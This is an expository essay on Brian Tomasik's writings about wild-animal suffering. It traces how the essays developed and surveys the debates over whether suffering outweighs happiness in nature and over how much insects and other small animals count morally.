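# Brian Tomasik's Essays on Wild-Animal Suffering

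## Where the essays came from

Brian Tomasik (born 1987) is an American essayist who writes about how to reduce suffering, especially that of animals. He has published on his own website since 2006, first as *Utilitarian Essays* and later as *Essays on Reducing Suffering*, and in the early years he wrote under the name Alan Dawrst. His best-known claim is that wild animals' lives probably contain more suffering than happiness. Wild animals vastly outnumber farm animals, and most are small and die very young. He concludes that people who care about animals should care about what happens to them in nature, and should begin with research and persuasion rather than quick intervention. The claim found its largest audience in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. *Brian Tomasik*, a short profile on the movement's EA Forum, credits him,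 "perhaps more than any other individual", with establishing wild-animal welfare as a field.

Wild-animal suffering means the suffering of animals living outside human control, from causes such as hunger, disease, weather, parasites and predators. Only sentient animals, those that can have experiences that feel good or bad, can suffer, and nobody has settled whether insects or newly hatched fish are sentient. A net-negative life contains more suffering than happiness. Net suffering in nature is the claim that total suffering across all wild animals exceeds total happiness. Most wild animals could have net-negative lives without this claim being true, since a minority of long, happy lives could in principle outweigh a majority of short, bad ones. Someone can also believe in net suffering and still think that most elephants have good lives.

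The argument relies on two older terms from ecology. An r-selected species has very many offspring and gives them little care, while a K-selected species has few and gives them a lot. In one breeding season a starling lays 4 to 6 eggs, a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000 and a scallop about 2 million. If a population neither grows nor shrinks, each parent leaves one survivor on average, so nearly all of the bullfrog's young must die before they breed.

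Tomasik's ethics are utilitarian. Utilitarians hold that the best action is the one that leads to the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, whoever feels it. Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering matters much more than adding happiness, or is all that matters, and Tomasik leans toward this view. But an ordinary utilitarian, who lets pleasure cancel an equal amount of pain, would also count nature as bad on balance if it contained more suffering than happiness. A negative utilitarian would need much less suffering to reach the same verdict.

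Tomasik handles doubt about sentience with expected value, an amount multiplied by the probability that it is real. In an interview he gave as Dawrst, The Hoover Hog's *Worlds of Suffering* (2008), he put the number of insects at a billion billion. Someone who gives insect sentience a one-in-a-million chance must therefore still count a trillion expected sufferers, over a hundred for every human. He told the same interviewer that similar reasoning had taken him from atheism to Christianity. He had accepted Pascal's wager, that even a small chance of eternal punishment ought to outweigh any finite loss.

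### How Tomasik reached the subject

Tomasik writes in *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering* that in May 2005 he read essays by Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose attack on factory farming did much to shape the modern animal movement. Singer convinced him that animals could suffer and that this mattered ethically. Singer had less to say about wild animals. In a 1973 reply to a question about predation, he defended leaving wildlife alone on practical grounds. In *Practical Ethics*, he considered a dam that would flood a valley and remarked that one might question whether animals in a natural environment have more pleasure than pain. He called the idea of calculating the answer "almost absurd", but added that the loss of future animal lives should still count in the decision.

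In July 2005 Tomasik was startled to read in the philosopher Bernard Rollin's *Animal Rights & Human Morality* that insects might be sentient. He spent several minutes working out how much suffering the world would contain if they were, and the spiders' webs in his basement took on "a new, horrible significance". He then read scientific reviews of pain in invertebrates. Around that time he was also checking whether a pair of shoes contained leather, and a friend told him this was insane because the chemicals that went into a shoe affected wild animals more than a small piece of cowhide did.

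At first, Tomasik took it for granted that preserving habitat was good for the animals in it. He had been president of his high school's environmental club for three years and had imagined a career as an environmental lawyer. He wrote an advocacy letter to help save one wild habitat and an 11-page paper on which policies would best reduce human impacts on wild animals.

The doubt appears in a letter Tomasik sent to Singer on 17 October 2005, when he was eighteen. He wrote that many insects live for a few days or weeks and then die what is presumably a painful death, and that he might choose not to exist over living such a life. He asked whether, if insects are sentient and their lives are bad on balance, a utilitarian would not have to support destroying the rainforest to prevent so many painful lives. This is the most contentious implication of the later essays, but the letter does not include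 their argument from surplus offspring. It relies on the short life, the bad death and imagining whether one would want to be the animal. Tomasik kept using that test. In the 2008 interview he said he would rather not exist than live as a fly for a few weeks and die in a spider's web, and he used the fly again in the 2009 essay.

Tomasik found firmer material in two academic papers. In *Human Diets and Animal Welfare* (2005), Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan calculated how many years of animal life would be prevented by changes in habitat, which brought the wild animals that a diet displaces into the ethics of eating. For simplicity, they gave a year of a wild animal's life the same moral value as a year of a farm animal's life. They noted in a footnote that if neither kind of animal had a life worth living, the best diet would be the one that led to the fewest years of animal life overall.

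The footnote cited Yew-Kwang Ng, a welfare economist whose *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) proposed a new science, welfare biology, to study how well or badly animals fare, especially in the wild. Ng also argued that suffering predominates in nature, because most species have more offspring than can survive to maturity. This gave a student who had come to the question through insects and spiders' webs a general reason that applied to most species.

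Tomasik also read several environmental ethicists, including Jennifer Everett on predation, but most of them did not persuade him. In June 2006 someone pointed him to *The Hedonistic Imperative* by David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology. Pearce attacked what he called our "Disneyfied" picture of nature. Tomasik thinks this may have been one of the last things that convinced him that the average value of life in the wild was far below zero once the pain of death was counted. According to Reducing Suffering's *History of this website*, when Tomasik wrote to Pearce with questions, Pearce asked how to encourage him to get a website and soon reserved the domain utilitarian-essays.com for him.

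### What others had already said

Other writers raised the problem of wild-animal suffering before Tomasik. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Nature*, published in 1874, that nearly everything people are hanged or imprisoned for doing to one another happens every day in nature. Mill was attacking the habit of treating the natural order as perfect, and Tomasik later used the passage as an epigraph. In 1984 the philosopher Steve Sapontzis published an article on predation. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, the founder of deep ecology, asked in 1991 whether people should try to relieve clear cases of extreme suffering in nature.

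The argument from surplus offspring is also older than Ng's work. Mark Sagoff used it in a 1984 paper on the "bad marriage" between animal liberation and environmental ethics. He quoted the science writer Fred Hapgood's estimates that a lioness may have 20 cubs in her lifetime, a trout 20,000 fry, and an oyster a hundred million young, with an average of one surviving to replace each parent. (In a footnote to Tomasik's online text, a reader doubts some of Hapgood's figures, such as 1,000 young for a mouse.) Sagoff concluded that the misery of animals in nature is far greater than every other form of suffering.

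Ng went furthest, arguing that reducing the number of typical wild individuals would, other things being equal, raise overall welfare. He wrote that such an individual is destined to starve, be captured or struggle in vain for a mate, in a passage that Tomasik quotes in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, on Reducing Suffering. The essays' central claim, the main reason for it and its most disturbing practical consequence were therefore all in print ten years before Tomasik read Singer.

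Tomasik built on this earlier work by using expected value to argue for focusing on the smallest animals. He told readers to picture wild animals as ants, copepods (tiny crustaceans) and small fish rather than lions or gazelles. He wrote for activists, in plain language and free of charge, while most of his predecessors had written for other academics. He also connected wild-animal suffering to the distant future, when people might carry ecosystems to places that have none.

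### The texts in order

In the summer of 2006 Tomasik wrote a mathematical analysis, which he now describes as long and overly complicated, of whether various environmental policies would raise or lower the total suffering of wild animals. Some of it went into *The Predominance of Wild-Animal Suffering over Happiness: An Open Problem*, which he first published in 2007. He subtitled it an open problem, though his private view was already firm by then. The philosopher Oscar Horta, with whom Tomasik began to correspond in 2008, lists the essay in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* as a 2009 work by Dawrst.

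*The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* followed in July 2009, also under the name Dawrst. The earlier essay had posed a problem, and the new one told animal advocates to respond by promoting concern for wild animals among people likely to listen. A blog post of 2 July 2009, *Life in the Wild, and Alan Dawrst*, recommended a Dawrst essay on suffering in the wild, which could have been either text. Tomasik also condensed the case into a short pamphlet, Reducing Suffering's *Most of the world's animal suffering occurs in nature* (2014). There he compared 24 billion land animals on farms with hundreds of billions of wild vertebrates and perhaps a billion billion invertebrates or more, and told readers who feared a plan to "police nature" that doing so would often cause more harm than good.

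He kept rewriting the 2009 essay. An undated Spanish translation, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *La importancia del sufrimiento de los animales salvajes*, preserves an earlier version. In it, Tomasik fears that future humans may create infinitely many new universes without considering the animals in them. He had also explained this worry about laboratory-made universes in the 2008 interview. The current English text replaces these universes with sentient computer simulations. The translation also includes a table of animal populations, with question marks beside several figures and no entry for fish, where the current text only refers readers to a separate essay. The translation has no section on when young animals become sentient, so Tomasik must have added that later. The section answers the obvious objection that deaths among eggs and larvae that feel nothing add no suffering.

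In November 2015 the peer-reviewed journal *Relations. Beyond Anthropocentrism* published a revised version under his real name. By then he was a research consultant at the Foundational Research Institute, which he had helped found and which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The online text, last edited in May 2020, is now on the Center's site.

### Two versions of one essay

The online and journal texts share most of their examples and many of their sentences, and differ mainly in emphasis. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009) opens with a summary that puts the far future first. Tomasik writes there that the suffering in nature today is tragic but small compared with the good or harm that technologically advanced descendants might do, and that the "#1 priority" is to make sure they prevent wild-animal suffering rather than multiply it.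 The journal abstract puts this concern last. In both versions, the body of the essay discusses space and simulations near the end.

In the online version, the case for net suffering rests on a personal judgement. Tomasik would give up several years of life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild, so he thinks most animals, except perhaps those that live longer than about three years, experience more suffering than enjoyment. He admits that this belief is somewhat controversial. He states it in a summary above the introduction and doesn't develop it as a separate step in the main text.

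In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik (2015) devoted the fourth of thirteen numbered sections to the claim. He describes the harms, then the short lives and large broods, and infers that most wild animals probably have lives not worth living. He then considers objections one at a time: that the young may not be sentient, that humans misjudge how animals feel, and that animals would kill themselves if their lives were not worth living. He dropped his earlier offer to trade years of life, and replaced his remark about preferring not to exist as an insect with "there are reasons to think" that not existing would be better. The impersonal wording makes the view sound better supported, but the evidence is much the same.

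The journal version is more careful on some points. Tomasik writes online that a "significant" fraction of the young of r-selected species may well be conscious when they die, but in the journal he calls the fraction "nontrivial". The list of earlier works on the subject grew from three to ten in the journal version and now included writings by Ng, the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Jeff McMahan. Only the online version has the caveat that endorphins may spare some prey the worst of being killed. In both versions, Tomasik writes that many animals in nature undeniably go through dreadful experiences, whether or not suffering outweighs happiness overall.

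Anyone quoting the journal version needs to take care. It seems to present a passage comparing broiler hens with wild animals as a quotation from Matheny and Chan, though online the passage is Tomasik's own prose. It also runs his sentences about prey animals hiding their pain into a quotation from a web page of the animal research office at the University of California, Los Angeles. And it cites Ng's 1995 theorem in its original form, because it was published four years before Ng and Zach Groff found a mathematical error in the theorem. The Center on Long-Term Risk version has a note on the error, in which Tomasik says he has not looked into the issue in depth.

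## Whether suffering outweighs happiness in nature

### Tomasik's case

Tomasik's case for net suffering starts with the hardship of ordinary life. Wild animals can't eat whenever they are hungry or go indoors when it is cold. In the Center on Long-Term Risk text, Tomasik describes starving bats in California whose ribs and backbones showed, birds whose feet froze to branches in ice storms, and birds with salmonellosis that shivered and wasted away over one to three days. Fear may also do lasting harm. Mice exposed to a cat they could not escape still had memory problems about four weeks later. Tomasik adds that an animal's calm appearance is little evidence of how it feels, because predators pick out prey that look weak, and prey have therefore evolved to hide their pain. These examples show that wild animals suffer often, but not how much they enjoy the time in between.

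Tomasik's argument depends more on how animals die. He quotes the zoologist Christopher McGowan on a lioness whose teeth are too short to reach the major blood vessels in a zebra's neck, so she has to suffocate it, which takes five or six minutes. Hyenas tear pieces from prey that are still alive. Tomasik thinks natural selection puts some limit on misery during life, since an animal too traumatised to function will not breed. Once death is certain, that limit disappears: "Evolution has no reason to prevent death from feeling unbearably awful." This is correct, but natural selection does not favour an awful death either. How much a dying animal feels is a by-product of whatever pain system helped its ancestors survive lesser injuries.

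Short lives matter because a painful death involves about the same amount of suffering however long the animal has lived, while a longer life offers more happiness to outweigh it. According to Tomasik, adult small mammals and birds live one to three years at most, and an adult horn fly lives two to four weeks.

Those figures are for animals that reach adulthood, and most never do. In a stable population, one offspring survives per parent, so a breeding pair of bullfrogs leaves two. Even if the female breeds only once and lays 6,000 eggs, the low end of her range, about 99.97% of her offspring die before they can replace their parents. For a scallop with 2 million eggs, no more than about one in a million survives.

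In the journal version, Tomasik argues that suffering prevails in nature if the young that die within days suffer more than they enjoy and vastly outnumber the survivors. This can hold even if some wild animals have good lives, as long as almost all the expected happiness and suffering in nature belongs to animals that live very briefly. The argument also requires that the young are sentient when they die and that their deaths cause them more suffering than their few days of life bring pleasure, neither of which the egg counts establish.

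### Why animals don't kill themselves

Tomasik gives several reasons why animals might not kill themselves even if their lives contain more suffering than happiness. Most animals probably don't understand death, much as someone in a nightmare feels fear without realising that waking up would end it. Evolution would also favour a will to live that is partly separate from how an animal feels, since animals without one would leave fewer descendants. Animals are also short-sighted. As a human example, Tomasik says he can never make himself vomit when he is nauseous, even when it would spare him two hours of misery.

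He also points out that hens in battery cages rarely kill themselves, though many people think the hens' lives are not worth living. He credits Howie Lempel with the reply that a caged animal may have fewer ways to hurt itself. The animals most able to contemplate suicide, perhaps chimpanzees, may have decent lives much of the time.

His remaining answer is that suicide would gain an animal little, because most of its suffering comes from dying and it has no painless way to die. He guesses that a young beetle's life may be close to neutral until its death. So for the most numerous animals, his case depends far more on how they die than on cold and hunger. Together, his answers show that we can't infer that animals' lives are good from the fact that they go on living, but they give no independent reason to think those lives are bad.

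Tomasik also considers whether humans misjudge animals' lives by imagining themselves in the animal's place. He concedes that a winter night that would be miserable for a person in a sweatshirt may be tolerable for an animal with thick fur, and that constant stress would harm the animal's body. But he thinks people may also underestimate animals' suffering. Readers who are warm, fed and safe may assume that life feels generally pleasant to everyone, and people tend to remember and anticipate events as better than they feel at the time. These biases are real, but nobody has measured which is larger when people think about animals such as minnows.

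### Michael Plant and the zebra

The philosopher Michael Plant accepted that nature contains a lot of suffering but said no one had shown that it outweighs happiness. He thought Tomasik focused on the worst minutes of animals' lives and said little about grazing, mating or time with the herd. In his view, aliens would make the same mistake if they noted only that humans fall ill, get stuck in traffic and grieve.

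Plant worked through the zebra to show how much the argument asks of a few minutes. Twenty-five years contain 13,140,000 minutes. If a zebra lives that long and takes six minutes to die, the life is about 2.19 million times as long as the death. Assume that the average minute before dying is slightly good. For the death to cancel the life, each minute of it must be about 2.19 million times as bad as an average minute is good. Plant found this very hard to believe. (His figure includes sleep. Counting only 16 waking hours a day, it falls to 1.46 million.)

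In a reply on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik pointed out that 25 years is probably closer to a zebra's maximum lifespan and that the average in the wild is about nine. That lowers the figure to about 790,000. He agreed that this change makes little difference to Plant's argument, though a much shorter life would make a very large difference.

| Animal | Length of life | Time spent dying | How many times worse dying must be, minute for minute |
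|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, Plant's figures | 25 years | 6 minutes | 2,190,000 |
| Zebra, Tomasik's lifespan | 9 years | 6 minutes | about 790,000 |
| Plant's second example | 1.15 years | 1 hour | about 10,000 |
| Very short-lived animal | 1 week | 10 minutes | about 1,000 |

The calculation gives a break-even point but doesn't measure how bad dying actually is. It shows that a death whose pain could hardly outweigh the happiness in a zebra's life might easily outweigh the happiness in a week-old animal's, so it is risky to generalize from one to the other. The multiples are also more plausible than they look, because they compare dying with an average minute of life, which might be only faintly pleasant. If the average minute is neutral, as Tomasik suspects for young beetles, any pain at death makes the whole life net-negative. Multiples based on an average lifespan also don't apply to animals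 that die early. For a foal that a lion kills at one month old, the multiple would be about 7,000.

Plant doubted that anyone could supply the missing number. People who disagree about which of two jugs holds more water can settle it by weighing them, but he saw no such test for a disagreement about a zebra's pain. He also rejected the test of imagining oneself as the animal, since someone may have no wish to be a rock star without thinking that rock stars are miserable. Tomasik answered that he had asked only whether being an insect was better than not existing, not whether people would swap places with one. But he agreed that people let their own feelings influence the exercise, and that someone might reject life as a dung beetle because eating dung sounds disgusting.

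Plant also objected that Tomasik had counted the pain of prey but left out the pleasure of predators, which may last for hours and which several lions may share. Tomasik doesn't contest this in his reply. Any total should include this pleasure, though when an animal starves or freezes, there is no predator's pleasure to offset its pain.

Plant's other complaint was that Tomasik had won readers over with the example of a zebra and then drawn his conclusion from insects and fish, whose capacity to suffer is much less certain. Tomasik granted that animals with few offspring are generally more sentient than those with many. He replied that the smaller animals probably still outweigh the larger ones because there are so many of them, and that fish, small birds and small mammals also produce surplus young. Plant accepted that he had lumped these animals together too quickly. His complaint still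 applies to Tomasik's rhetoric, because the vivid examples come from the animals whose balance of happiness and suffering least supports Tomasik's conclusion.

### How much depends on values

Tomasik's main answer to Plant was that no fact settles how intense an experience is or how pains and pleasures compare. He likens asking whether an animal's life contains more suffering than happiness to asking whether Alice is a better employee than Barbara. An employer can count finished projects, revenue or praise from colleagues, but must decide which of them matters. A researcher could likewise count nerve-cell firings in the parts of the brain linked to pleasure and pain, but would still have to decide whether one firing cancels another.

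Tomasik describes himself as close to a strong negative utilitarian, so he finds it very clear that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. He thinks a minute in the jaws of feeding lions obviously outweighs millions of minutes of mild happiness. He suspects that most people would accept the minute of pain in exchange for the happiness, though a significant minority would refuse. He also grants that many people, perhaps a majority, would judge a zebra's full 25 years to be a good life on balance. He thinks more than half of people might plausibly conclude that suffering predominates in nature as a whole if they knew every relevant fact, but he calls this "pretty unclear".

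Plant responded that this undermined the original essay, because if no fact settles the comparison, Tomasik can't report as a finding that there is more suffering than happiness. Plant is largely right about the presentation. A reader of the 2009 or 2015 text would take the claim to be about animals and would not guess how much of Tomasik's confidence came from his ethics. In their later exchange, Tomasik accepted that such claims need a note on how the writer defines happiness and suffering. With that note, the claim is that nature is bad on balance given a certain exchange rate between pain and pleasure.

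People's exchange rates differ enormously. In a discussion under Schönberg's *Why we need to resist the idea of net negative lives* (2026), one participant equated a second of excruciating pain with 24 hours of healthy life, a ratio of 86,400 to 1. Hans Schönberg, an ethics teacher, said he would accept ten minutes of such pain for the same 24 hours, which is 144 to 1. If dying is excruciating and the rest of an animal's life is as good as healthy human life, both rates make a nine-year zebra's life good, because the ratio would have to be about 790,000 to 1 for the pain of dying to cancel out the rest. For an animal that lives a week and takes ten minutes to die, the break-even ratio is about 1,000 to 1, so its life is good at Schönberg's rate and bad at the other. Both rates are guesses, but neither man needs to be a negative utilitarian to hold his view.

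For readers who don't share Tomasik's values, the claim that suffering outweighs happiness is weak for large, long-lived animals, but it remains a serious possibility for very short-lived ones if they are sentient and their deaths are as painful as they look.

### Browning and Veit's case for good lives

In the fullest academic reply, *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), the philosophers Browning and Veit examined the usual reasons for pessimism one at a time and argued that good lives are at least as plausible as bad ones.

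Browning and Veit first consider how much animals suffer when they are killed. Many predators kill quickly, with a bite to the skull or neck, because prey might otherwise escape. Badly injured prey may also feel less pain than an observer would suppose. The explorer David Livingstone described a lion's attack on him as "dreamy" and noticed his injuries only after he got away. Rats exposed to a cat become less sensitive to pain, and the effect disappears when experimenters give them a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids. Browning and Veit suggest that this numbing evolved because pain would hinder escape, and that it also reduces the suffering of animals that don't get away.

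This is a good answer to the idea that evolution does nothing to ease death. But a rat that feels less pain may still be terrified, and Browning and Veit acknowledge that some human victims of severe injury report extreme pain. Tomasik had already pointed to a filmed warthog that screams for about two and a half minutes as a predator suffocates it. Numbing during an attack would also do little for an animal that starves. Browning and Veit expect slow deaths to be less intense and, for most animals, still short compared with the rest of life. That is reasonable for a deer but less so for a larva that dies a few days after hatching.

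They distinguish fear from caution in animals' daily lives. Prey change where they feed when predators are nearby, but an animal can weigh risks without feeling afraid all day, and chronic stress would damage its health. They note that the experiments on mice and rats used captive animals that could not escape. They then list pleasures that pessimists tend to leave out. Hungry animals enjoy eating, and cold ones find comfort in a warm den. Young animals play, birds seem to enjoy singing, and exploring may be pleasant in itself. They add that being alive may itself feel mildly good, since an animal that enjoys existing has a reason to protect its life.

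The last suggestion would matter most if true, because even a slight pleasure adds up over thousands of hours. It is also the most speculative, since hunger, pain and fear could keep an animal alive without that pleasure. The list of pleasures is harder to dismiss, because Tomasik spends pages on the ways animals die and writes almost nothing about play.

Browning and Veit answer the argument from surplus offspring by saying that counting bad lives does not measure suffering. They borrow Oscar Horta's example of an Atlantic cod that produces up to two million eggs. Horta supposes that 10% of the eggs hatch, and that each hatchling has a 10% chance of being sentient and suffers for ten seconds before it dies. That comes to 200,000 seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days. Two survivors live for 16 years each. Browning and Veit rate the suffering at 100 out of 100 and the survivors' lives at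 only 0.1, and report that pleasure still outweighs suffering by more than eight to one.

Browning and Veit's own inputs give a ratio of about five to one, so happiness still outweighs suffering. But that result depends on the assumption that each hatchling takes ten seconds to die. If each took one minute and everything else stayed the same, suffering would outweigh happiness. The example proves that a species can lose nearly all its young and still contain more happiness than suffering. Whether this is true of cod depends on how long their young take to die, and Horta's ten-second figure was a supposition. Browning and Veit acknowledge that without measurements of wild animals' welfare, both sides are relying on intuition.

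### The 2025 restatement

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, restated the pessimistic case in *Most Animals Have Bad Lives*, an August post for the EA Forum. He asks readers to imagine a week alone in a world of hunger, disease and predators, followed by a painful death. He says this is the life of nearly every conscious animal, and that nobody would accept ten minutes of torture in exchange for one more week of life. This is Tomasik's argument, stated more confidently. It focuses on fish and insects from the start, so it avoids Plant's complaint about the zebra.

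Bentham's Bulldog adds a new calculation about fish. *Optimism about Wild Fish Welfare* (York, 2024) argues that wild fish are just as likely to have neutral or good lives as bad ones. Reworking York's numbers, Bentham's Bulldog finds about 190 trillion years of conscious dying among fish each year, against 540 trillion years of conscious adult life. He then uses inputs he thinks are more realistic. For each adult that breeds, he assumes 500,000 eggs, 10,000 early larvae that take ten minutes to die, and 1,000 later larvae that take a day. He gives adults a 75% chance of being conscious, later larvae 50% and early larvae 10%. On these figures, fish spend about 1.8 times as long dying young as living as adults.

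If that is right, the brevity of death no longer supports the optimist's case. For suffering to outweigh happiness, dying would need to be only about half as bad, minute for minute, as adult life is good. But almost all of the time spent dying comes from the later larvae, which are assumed to take a day to die. If they took an hour instead, the ratio of time spent dying to adult life would fall from 1.8 to about 0.1, and dying would have to be about ten times as bad as adult life is good. That is still far less than in the zebra's case. However, Bentham's Bulldog offers little evidence that the larvae take a day to die, and it is doubtful that a starving larva suffers intensely for the whole day.

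The best replies in the comments question whether such animals feel injury as humans do. A commenter named ASB, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman among others, argues that losing a limb harms a human's chances of reproducing far more than any one meal could improve them, but an animal with thousands of siblings and a tiny chance of breeding might do well to risk a limb for one good meal or one mating. If feelings evolved to track those stakes, such an animal might feel success intensely and injury much less. Linch, who had defended eating honey in *Eating Honey is (Probably) Fine, Actually*, goes further, suggesting that the rare insect that reaches adulthood may experience enough pleasure to outweigh the brief suffering of its many dead siblings.

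Tomasik accepts part of this. He writes that r-selected animals may suffer less from a given injury because they have less to lose. Bentham's Bulldog puts little weight on it. He prefers to look at behaviour, and says that dying fish act as if they were in severe pain. He adds that if evolution saves effort on pain in animals that will soon die, it should save effort on pleasure too. Linch objects that he overrates the behavioural evidence, and there is something to this. A fish that thrashes wants very badly to get away, but its thrashing can't be set on a scale beside the pleasure of its last meal. (Theory does not break the tie: the corrected version of Ng's model leaves the balance open, as Freitas-Groff (2019), in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer*, explained.)

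In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026), Lukas Gloor criticized a related idea, that evolution will dull any suffering an animal is likely to face and can hardly avoid. He doubts that a single variable, which selection could simply reduce, controls how much an animal suffers. Also, the few animals that survive to pass on their genes may need strong pain to stay alive. A pain system that helps one larva in a thousand could therefore spread even though it only hurts the other 999. Gloor thinks people would learn more about the balance of happiness and suffering in nature by studying individual animals up close than from arguments of this kind.

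## Whether insects and other short-lived animals suffer, and how much

### How many there are

Very small animals are so numerous that almost any estimate of total suffering in nature depends on how much weight it gives them. In his population estimates on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik puts wild mammals at 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) to 10¹² and land arthropods, which include insects, spiders, mites and springtails, at 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹. Even with the lowest arthropod estimate and the highest mammal estimate, there are 100,000 land arthropods for every wild mammal. Nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil and on the seabed, are even more numerous.

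The biologists Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo published their own estimates in 2018, rounded to the nearest power of ten.

| Animals | Tomasik's number | Bar-On and colleagues' number | Their mass, in billions of tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 0.06 |
| Wild mammals | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | none given | 0.007 |
| Wild birds | 10¹¹ to 4 × 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 0.002 |
| Fish | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ or more | 10¹⁵ | 0.7 |
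| Land arthropods | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 0.2 |
| Marine arthropods | about 10¹⁸ (copepods only) | 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Nematodes | 10²⁰ to 10²² | 10²¹ | 0.02 |

Land arthropods outnumber humans by about a hundred million to one but weigh about three times as much in total. Nematodes outnumber every other group in the table but together weigh a third as much as humans. So it matters a great deal whether each animal counts equally or in proportion to its size.

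The two sets of numbers agree well, partly because they share sources. For land arthropods, both use a 1960 estimate by the entomologist C. B. Williams, who multiplied soil counts from one research station in south-east England by the Earth's land area and lowered the result to allow for cold regions. Tomasik thinks the soil counts included mites and springtails, which make up most of the arthropods in soil. If so, most of the "10¹⁸ insects" in his essays are not insects as biologists now define them.

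The blogger Venkateshan K argued that Tomasik's population figures for mammals and birds are too high because ecologists tend to study places where animals are plentiful. He estimated that there are about 25 billion wild mammals and fewer than 2 billion wild birds. Tomasik replied with a rough check based on the rabbits and chipmunks around his house in rural New York, but cautioned against taking it too seriously. Little in his argument depends on these figures, and he thinks people who care only about mammals and birds should probably work on farm animals instead.

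### The expected-value argument

The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood made his students anaesthetize insects before painful experiments. If insects feel nothing, the students lose a few minutes, but if insects feel pain, skipping the anaesthetic could cause agony. Tomasik (2009), in *Do Bugs Feel Pain?*, agreed with the sentiment but preferred to multiply the possible suffering by the probability that insects are sentient, because this is fairer to animals we know can suffer. He put that probability at about 40% and thought insects would still tend to account for most of the total suffering if it were only 1%.

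In an invented example, there are 10¹⁸ insects, a 1% chance that they are sentient, and a weight of 1/10,000, meaning a sentient insect's experience counts for a ten-thousandth of a human's. Multiplying these gives 10¹² human equivalents, over a hundred times the human population. With a weight of one in a million, the result is 10¹⁰, close to the number of people alive. With one in a billion, it is ten million, about the population of a large city. Nobody knows the right weight, and people disagree about it by larger factors than about the probability.

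The multiplication shows that insects could matter a lot, but a separate argument is needed to show that they suffer on balance. If insects are sentient and mostly enjoy their lives, 10¹² human equivalents is an enormous amount of happiness.

Many people distrust this kind of reasoning because a tiny probability can determine their choices if it is multiplied by a large enough number. In the LessWrong discussion *Thinking insect suffering is the biggest deal in the world*, one participant pointed out that a reasonable person can't give zero probability to the idea that characters in stories matter morally, but wouldn't let that idea dominate every decision. This is a good objection to the one-in-a-million chance that Tomasik used in his 2008 interview. It is much weaker against a probability of 40%, or even 1%. But the same arithmetic also applies to nematodes, which are about a thousand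 times as numerous as land arthropods, and to single-celled protozoa, whose number Tomasik puts at 10²³ to 10²⁵. Anyone who wants to count insects but not these organisms needs a reason other than the arithmetic. Tomasik is willing to give protozoa a very small amount of moral weight.

Averaging over possible weights also gives different results depending on the unit. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that an insect counts as much as a human and that it counts for a millionth as much. If the unit is one human, an insect is worth about half a human on average. If the unit is one insect, a human is worth about 500,000 insects on average, which makes an insect worth only 1/500,000 of a human. The same beliefs therefore give two values for an insect that differ by a factor of 250,000. The conflict would disappear if there were a fact about how much each animal feels, in a common unit.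 But Tomasik wrote in a later note to his essay that he no longer thinks insect sentience is a question of fact. He now sees it as a matter of how much people would care about insects after long reflection, which leaves him without a neutral unit for the average. He guessed that preventing one dog's suffering was worth about as much as preventing that of 100 insects.

### Weighting by brain size

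A common way to choose a weight is to count neurons. Reducing Suffering's *The Importance of Insect Suffering* argues that insects collectively still outweigh humans by this measure, because they outnumber humans by about a billion to one, while a human has only about a million times as many neurons as an insect. That would put insects ahead by a thousand to one.

This margin is too large if most of the animals are mites and springtails. According to a comment under *Small animals have enormous brains for their size*, Tomasik has estimated that a springtail has about 5,800 neurons, far fewer than the 100,000 to a million he gives for insects. If we use that figure for all 10¹⁸ land arthropods and assume 100 billion neurons per human, the arthropods have about seven times as many neurons as humanity. Their expected total is still about three times the human one after multiplying by Tomasik's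 40%, but only 7% of it after multiplying by 1%.

Tomasik is undecided about whether brain size should matter at all. In Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, he credits Robert Wiblin with a simple argument that it should. Imagine a mouse, and then a "Mouse+" with the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Since Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can and more, the extra parts should presumably count for something. Another argument, from a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, involves a digital brain. Slide an insulator down the middle of every wire, so that two identical brains now run side by side. If this doesn't double the amount of experience, each half must be worth half of the original, which suggests that value depends on size. (Bostrom himself thinks the insulator does create a second mind.)

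On the other hand, how much a pain matters may depend on how large it is relative to the rest of the animal's experience. Tomasik imagines a man doing jumping jacks to music. His knee sends 50 pain signals while his brain produces 500 pleasant ones, so he barely notices the pain. A snail that receives 50 pain signals against five pleasant ones recoils at once. The snail's experience may be much worse, even though the number of pain signals is the same. But this view also has a consequence that hardly anyone accepts. A branch predictor, the part of a computer chip that guesses which instruction comes next, can only be right or wrong, so every wrong guess is the worst outcome it can have and would matter a great deal.

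Tomasik also thinks small brains deserve more weight per neuron because they have less redundancy. By one count, honeybee workers have 59 distinct behaviours and moose have 22. As a compromise, he suggests multiplying the number of animals by the square root of their brain size. Assuming springtail-sized brains and a 1% chance of sentience, this gives land arthropods about 300 times as much total weight as humanity, compared with 7% as much under plain neuron counting.

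However, he gives a reason to stay closer to plain neuron counting when judging whether nature is good or bad. A human brain could be treated as a million insect-sized parts, of which 100,000 are in distress at any moment. If a punch in the face raises that number to 200,000, it adds 100,000 insects' worth of distress, not a million, so the harm from a single injury grows more slowly than brain size. Over a whole life, though, the parts in distress add up roughly in proportion to brain size. Whether nature contains net suffering depends on whole lives, so Tomasik's reasoning supports weighting animals roughly by neuron count, the option that favours insects least.

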